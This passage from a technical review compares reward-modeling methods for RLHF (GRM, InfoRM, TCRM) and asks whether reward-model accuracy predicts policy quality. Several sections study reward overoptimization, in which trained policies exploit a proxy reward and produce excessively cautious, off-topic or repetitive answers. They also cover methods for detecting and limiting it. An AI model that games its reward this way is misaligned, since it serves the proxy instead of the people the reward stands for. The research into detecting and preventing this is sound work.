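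It's also not certain that GRM works by preserving knowledge of language. Yang and colleagues replaced the text loss with the DPO loss, which trains the model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one but doesn't require either to be probable text. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as the text loss, reaching 79.2% on HHH Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, it reached only 71.6%, compared with 78.7% for the text loss. Learning to write the preferred answer therefore seems to matter when labels are scarce, though a second task of either kind may be enough when they are plentiful.

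To test for overoptimization, the team used a separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 20,000 pairs, and the team trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those labels. In best-of-N sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, answers chosen by the 7B GRM gained about 1.5 points on the gold model's scale, while those chosen by the ordinary model gained about 0.5. In PPO, the gold scores of policies trained with the other reward models began to fall early, even as their training rewards kept rising. For policies trained with GRM, gold scores and training rewards rose together.

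GRM also performed well when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Mistakes by real labelers, such as repeatedly preferring a confident wrong answer, are less random and so harder to average out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not reflect real data, and they didn't test models above 10 billion parameters.

### InfoRM: leaving out irrelevant detail

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, were concerned that a representation contains too much. It can reflect an answer's length, tone and formatting along with its content, and a reward model can lower its training loss by relying on any feature that happens to accompany preferred answers. Their solution is an information bottleneck, which squeezes the representation through a layer where storing information has a cost. The aim is to maximize

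I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text of the answers, S their compressed representation and Y the label. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when S predicts the label. The second is large when S also contains details of the answers that the label doesn't account for.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM uses an approximation. For each dimension of the compressed representation, the model outputs a mean m and a spread s, then draws a random value:

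z = m + s · ε

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. A small network turns these values into the reward. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus β times a cost for both answers, which for each dimension is

cost = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

If m is 0 and s is 1 for every answer, the dimension contains only noise and the penalty is zero. If m is 2 and s is 0.1, the network can read the value quite precisely, but the penalty is about 3.8. Storing a feature is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss enough to offset its penalty. The approximation penalizes all information about an answer, relevant or not, and relies on the relevant features to meet this condition.

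This means that the labels alone determine which features count as relevant. Miao and colleagues give length as an example of an irrelevant feature that reward models learn. But if labelers pick the longer answer 60% of the time, length helps predict their choices, and storing it takes only a single dimension. The bottleneck should help most with weak or accidental patterns, but it can't distinguish a real preference from a bias that most labelers share.

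In simulations with another gold reward model, InfoRM prevented the fall in gold scores that occurred with an ordinary reward model, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It also did better than an ordinary reward model combined with a KL penalty, at every penalty strength tested. With the ordinary model, penalties above 0.001 began to limit the policy's improvement.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later compared InfoRM with ordinary reward models on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, InfoRM was 2.3 points more accurate on RewardBench and 0.7 points more accurate on RM-Bench. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two methods were almost equally accurate. One would expect this if the bottleneck removes patterns that hold only in the training data.

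### Detecting overoptimization from outliers

InfoRM's compressed representation can also help detect overoptimization. In 2024, Miao's team plotted InfoRM's representations of a policy's answers before and after PPO. They had GPT-4 label answers as overoptimized if they were excessively cautious, off the point, or repetitive and meaningless. Most of these lay far from the policy's answers from before PPO. When the team used an ordinary reward model's representation instead, many of the outliers were normal answers.

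Their first measure, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the policy's answers into clusters and finds the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from before PPO. It multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results. If one cluster has 90 answers and a distance of 0.2, and another has 10 answers and a distance of 5, the index is 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared.

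The index has no natural cutoff, because its size depends on the number of answers and the scale of the representation. The 2025 version instead tests each answer separately, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations from before PPO. This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the usual spread is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between them. An answer that is off by 1 in both directions has a D² of 0.5² + 10², or about 100, nearly all of it from the direction in which answers rarely vary.

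If the representations follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary answers exceed a known cutoff (9.2 for two dimensions). The share of the policy's answers above the cutoff is called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP. It stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. The 1% isn't a reliable rate of false alarms, because the researchers transformed the representations and dropped extreme ones to make the normal distribution fit better.

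Miao and colleagues also used the distance during training by subtracting γ · D from each answer's reward, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy use quite different words as long as the whole answer's representation stays close to familiar ones. The table shows how often each Llama 3 8B policy won and lost when GPT-4 compared their answers; the rest were ties.

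| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts: wins, losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins, losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfoRM against ordinary | 40.5%, 20.1% | 69.2%, 6.5% |
| InfoRM against ordinary with KL penalty | 63.1%, 12.1% | 25.1%, 27.3% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty against ordinary with KL penalty | 71.2%, 6.9% | 42.1%, 18.8% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty against InfoRM with KL penalty | 62.4%, 16.8% | 32.0%, 26.0% |

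InfoRM was clearly better on helpfulness. On harmlessness prompts, the bottleneck alone did no better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and on Qwen2.5-7B it did worse, winning 29.7% of comparisons and losing 37.8%. Some overoptimization remained on these prompts. The distance penalty removed much of it, but was only slightly better than a KL penalty on the same prompts.

The distance is less useful as a warning once it is part of the reward. A policy that loses reward for producing outliers will produce fewer of them, so its low MOP is weak evidence that its answers are good. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence. Outliers are also defined relative to the model before PPO, so a much better answer may look like one.

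### TCRM: predicting the outcome at every token

Nikulkov trains the scores at earlier tokens, which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores, to predict the final one. The method, temporally coherent reward modeling or TCRM, adds two terms for each answer. With r_k as the score after token k and r_end as the final score, they are

lookahead loss = Σ (r_k − r_end)²

smoothness loss = Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²

The total loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.01 times the lookahead loss and 0.1 times the smoothness loss. In both added terms, training treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Nikulkov writes that this protects the accuracy of the final score. But in the paper's comparison for the lookahead loss, training without fixing the later score did about as well or better at every weight.

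These losses can produce a score for each token from labels on whole answers, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is an average. Suppose four training solutions start with the same step, and three end with a score of 2 and one with a score of −2. The lookahead loss is lowest when the score after the shared step is their average, 1. If the solutions then diverge and the next step makes the outcome clear, the score should rise to 2 for the three good solutions and fall to −2 for the bad one. The change in score, +1 or −3, can serve as the reward for that step. The changes over an answer add up to the final score minus the score at the start. This method doesn't require annotators to mark the mistake, as span-labeled rewards do. Few real answers start with exactly the same words, so the model has to learn these averages from similar beginnings.

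PPO's value model makes the same kind of prediction, and the standard ways of training it closely match TCRM's two losses. The lookahead loss corresponds to training it toward the final result, and the smoothness loss corresponds to training it toward the next prediction.

Nikulkov trained reward models on about 72,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. The table gives pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs:

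| Starting model | First half of answers: ordinary, TCRM | Whole answers: ordinary, TCRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0%, 63.5% | 83.9%, 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0%, 74.3% | 90.3%, 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1%, 88.9% | 93.5%, 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1%, 84.7% | 92.6%, 92.5% |

TCRM made scores for partial answers much more accurate and left scores for whole answers almost unchanged. Its smoothness and lookahead losses work better together. With Llama and the chosen weights, accuracy on half answers was 61% with smoothness alone, 78% with lookahead alone, and 85% with both. A lookahead weight of 1 lowered accuracy on whole answers to 73%.

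The partial scores are less reliable on unfamiliar data. A TCRM trained on the Skywork pairs got 58.0% on half answers from Anthropic's comparisons, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary model.

In one example, the answer to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers contains 10 where it should have 8. TCRM's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. A version of TCRM trained on mathematics averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method that used only outcome labels. The version trained on Skywork's general preferences scored only 23.7, so finding errors in mathematics depended heavily on mathematical training data.

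On ProcessBench, a 7B Qwen model trained on step labels scored 73.5, so the 72B model's lead over TCRM isn't mainly due to size. But two 8B Llama models trained on step labels scored only 28.4 and 26.6, well below TCRM. The quality of the labels and the starting model evidently matter a lot.

A partial score estimates how good an answer will be if someone like the people who wrote the training data finishes it, so a flawed beginning could still score well if those people usually repaired such beginnings. The estimates are also too cautious. Nikulkov found that high partial scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores, and low partial scores by even lower ones.

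### Using TCRM in policy training

TCRM reduced the memory and time PPO needed but didn't improve the policy. PPO normally trains a separate value model, which Nikulkov replaced with a frozen TCRM that also supplied the reward. This reduced peak GPU memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. A separate reward model scored the resulting policy comparably to one trained the usual way.

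For a closer comparison, Nikulkov trained a small adapter on top of TCRM to serve as the value model. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy's answers on 33.7% of prompts and the ordinary policy's on 34.3%. The adapter version saved as much memory as the frozen one but didn't save any time. Developers who use GRPO wouldn't save memory or time this way, because GRPO doesn't need a value model.

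In these experiments, the policy still received its reward at the end of each answer, and PPO used TCRM's partial scores only to help estimate advantages. Nikulkov leaves using these scores as token-level rewards to future work. Using them that way would carry the same risk of exploitation as process rewards.

TCRM had uneven effects on RewardBench 2, which tests judgments of whole answers from a wider range of tasks. It raised the overall score from 47.4 to 53.2 for Qwen3 8B, from 73.4 to 74.4 for Qwen3 32B, and from 67.3 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered the score from 72.2 to 71.1 for Qwen3 14B, although the paper describes the improvement at larger sizes as consistent.

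### Whether the aims are compatible

GRM and InfoRM seem to push a representation in opposite directions. To predict the next word of an answer, a representation has to retain a lot about the words so far, including much detail that InfoRM's penalty discourages. The conflict may be avoidable, since GRM's text loss could act on the body while the bottleneck sits in a small layer above it. TCRM's losses could be added to either method. They depend only on scores, so like the Bradley–Terry loss they don't directly protect any part of the representation that the head doesn't use.

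None of these papers compares its method with the other two or with the contrastive loss, and their results come from different training data and tests. The evidence for GRM is the most relevant to a developer with few labels, because its gains on unfamiliar prompts were largest with the smaller dataset. TCRM makes more sense for someone who needs to judge unfinished answers.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, give a reason to doubt that any single representation will suit every purpose. Their work concerns general reinforcement learning and doesn't test language reward models. They study forward-backward learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behavior, without rewards, how likely each action is to lead to each later situation. Given a reward, it should then be able to work out a good policy without further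 training. They prove that an exact representation of this kind needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of situation and action, so a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves would need 400. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values will be badly wrong for some rewards. Language has far more possible situations than any model has dimensions, since every unfinished text counts as one. The proof doesn't show that the rewards people care about are among those that fail, and developers usually retrain the body for each new reward model anyway. The result is mainly a reason not to freeze a representation learned from one set of preferences and expect it to work for a very different set. A less ambitious version of the method, which learns about one fixed policy and then improves on it once, performed 24% better on average than forward-backward learning across ten simulated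 control domains, before any further training.

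## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Most of the gains in the earlier sections are in accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Developers want a better policy, though, and the few results for trained policies suggest that a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict the quality of the policy it trains. Pretraining helped POLAR's 7B reward model train a better policy without making the reward model more accurate on average. Nath and colleagues' contrastive term clearly raised AUROC but improved the policy only slightly.

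### Overoptimization in the 2022 experiments

One reason for the gap is overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The later tests of GRM and InfoRM also used a gold reward model.

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked its score from the gold model.

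They measured the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so 1,000 answers give about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gold score has fallen to 0.75, even though the highest proxy score among the answers has kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

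Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size performed near chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going through the same labels four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or the amount of data. This is the best argument for accuracy as a measure. But the held-out pairs came from the same policy that the proxies would later score, and all the proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels. Comparisons of published reward models rarely meet either condition.

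In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

The models are now old, and the gold model is smaller than many of today's ordinary reward models, but the general pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new law, which includes the amount of preference data, fits with R² values of 0.97 to 0.99. A gold model still can't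 reproduce the gap between what people label as better and what they really want. Gao and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their study.

### RewardBench 2 and the origin of the reward model

Developers can't run PPO with every candidate reward model, so they usually choose one by its benchmark score. Early evidence suggested that this works badly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

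Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder test and checked it against both uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real questions that people asked chatbots and that no earlier test had used. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Five parts of the test cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

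A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling well. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. They used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate the answers because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice hardly mattered.

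They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column below uses a different set of tests, so its values can't be compared with those in the last column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
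| Three weak ones from the Tulu family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models but did not help distinguish among the nine in the first row. Their benchmark scores differ by up to 19 points, but the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is about −0.25, which means little with nine models.

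The last row is more worrying because its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices in best-of-16, yet barely improved the policy through PPO. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so different later training was enough to cause the problem. The researchers ran PPO only with reward models that tokenize text the same way as the policy, so we don't know how one from an unrelated family would have done.

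Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own policy's model family, instead of downloading the original. This seems sensible as a default, but a reward model from a different family doesn't always do harm. POLAR's larger reward model improved Llama 3.1 8B a good deal despite coming from another family, perhaps because it uses reference answers or was pretrained on text from many policies.

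### Why the spread of the scores matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for results like these. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but policy training also depends on how far apart it scores them. The paper focuses on reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to answers from the current policy.

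Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often, and A is the best and D the worst. Two reward models rank them identically:

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide spread | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.45 |
| Narrow spread | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.0005 |

Both reward models have perfect accuracy, and best-of-N sampling would return A with either. The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and the gradient for that number is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For A, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 with the first reward model and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with the second, so the policy starts to move towards A 30 times faster with the first.

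In this example, multiplying the second model's scores by 30 would remove the difference, and so would GRPO's normalization, but real scores contain errors. If a harmless change in wording shifts a score by 0.02, the first model still puts neighboring answers in the right order, because their scores are 0.6 apart. In the second model, neighboring scores are only 0.02 apart, so the shift is as large as the gap, and multiplying the scores would multiply the shift too. Razin and colleagues make a similar point about noise in the estimated gradient, and rescaling the rewards didn't change the pattern in their preliminary tests.

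They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the second model's variance is 900 times smaller, so the minimum time is about ten times longer. They also prove, for the simple kind of policy above, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. This can happen when the inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

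Reward variance also depends on which policy's answers the reward model is scoring. A reward model may give one policy's typical answers widely different scores and another's nearly the same score, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This could explain the results with the Llama-based reward models in the PPO runs, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance in those runs.

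To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, all labeled by ArmoRM. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. They first put all the rewards on a common scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

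| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Only UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the gold score much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy could even produce a higher gold score than training on the gold model itself. In longer runs, the gold score leveled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. So accuracy still matters, mostly for how far training can go before overoptimization sets in.

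After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either did alone, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not be typical.

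The two accuracy columns may matter more to developers than the theorem. The third reward model is 13 points more accurate than the first on UltraFeedback pairs, but 7 points less accurate on the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Standard benchmarks resemble the UltraFeedback column because their answers come from models other than the one being trained.

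High reward variance isn't enough to train a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, including two versions of GRM, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in the reward being trained on, but the gold score didn't rise to match. The reward model that gave the best gold score varied by policy.

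### A frozen model that reads images

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) found that benchmark scores can mislead for best-of-N sampling too. They left Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text, unchanged and trained only a linear head on its hidden vectors, with as few as 2,048 parameters. The head learned to score a caption from the web higher than an edited copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. The training needed no preference labels, though the researchers used a labeled benchmark to choose which layer to read. A layer partway up worked 5.8 points better than the last one.

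With the 32B model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test for reward models that judge answers about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a modest standard because it dates from 2024. On another benchmark, the same Qwen model scored 64.6% when the researchers asked it to judge and 59.9% with the head.

A head's benchmark score is a poor guide to what it has learned. The team trained two heads on different kinds of caption edits. They scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but 72.0% and 78.4% at spotting invented details on another. The head that was worse at spotting invented details was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning.

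The researchers then had the heads pick from 16 answers. On 500 hard questions about images, with an 8B policy, the 2B head picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the 8B head 74.0%, although the 8B head had done better on the benchmarks. With a 2B policy, the 8B head did better. When the 8B policy was confidently wrong, both heads did better than choosing the most common answer, but choosing the answer with the highest probability under the plain 2B model worked about as well (76.0%).

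What did help was training on the policy's own mistakes. The team sampled answers from the policies, had automatic checks separate right ones from wrong ones, and trained the head on 3,462 pairs of these. For questions, the check compared the answer with a known one. For captions, it looked for objects that weren't in the image. The last column averages four sets of captions:

| How the caption was chosen | VL-RewardBench | Captions with an absent object |
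| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's single most likely caption | – | 37% |
| 8B head trained on edited captions | 68.2% | 40% |
| 2B head trained on the policy's checked answers | 61.5% | 32% |

The head with the lowest benchmark score was the only one that improved the captions. The gain also appeared on held-out captions (4.1 points), and a similar procedure helped choose among generated images. But the same check supplied the labels and measured the result, so the captions may have improved only in the way the check measures. Each selection result also comes from a single training run.

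These gains are in choosing answers, not in training a policy. When Li and colleagues trained the 2B policy with DPO, randomly chosen pairs reduced invented objects about as much as checked pairs did.

Some of this should carry over to text. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same, and a reward model for text also learns whatever distinguishes the answers in its training pairs. Razin and colleagues' results, all on text, also favor pairs from the policy itself. The frozen model is less likely to carry over, since a frozen body did worst in Yang and colleagues' tests on text. The automatic checks have close equivalents in mathematics and code but not in ordinary conversation.

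The finding about best-of-N and the correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 can both hold, because the correlation covers 113 reward models ranging from very bad to very good, while Li and colleagues compared a few heads with similar scores. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones without showing which of two good ones to use. In most papers on new training methods, researchers are trying to show a difference between two good reward models.

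### What a fair comparison would need

To compare forum pretraining with a contrastive loss, for example, researchers would have to start both reward models from the same language model and fine-tune them on the same labels. If one method trains on much more text, they would also need a control model trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary language modeling, which POLAR's experiments lacked. They would have to train each reward model, as well as the policy, several times.

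A reward model's accuracy would still be worth reporting if it were measured on the policy's own answers, and again later in training, when those answers have changed. Reporting the variance of the rewards on the same answers would help explain why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly.

The policy tests should cover best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning separately, since a reward model can work well for one and poorly for the other. At least one policy should come from a different family than the reward model. The KL penalty and learning rate should be tuned separately for each method, and the tests should measure quality throughout training, because a method that is ahead after one pass may be behind after five. Malik and colleagues trained policies with nine quite different reward models, and the policies scored within 1.2 points of one another, so a one-point gain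 should be confirmed with repeated runs.

Finally, the judge of the policy has to be independent of the reward. Human judges or checkable answers are best. If those cost too much, a model can judge instead, provided that it didn't label the training pairs and that the researchers report answer length.
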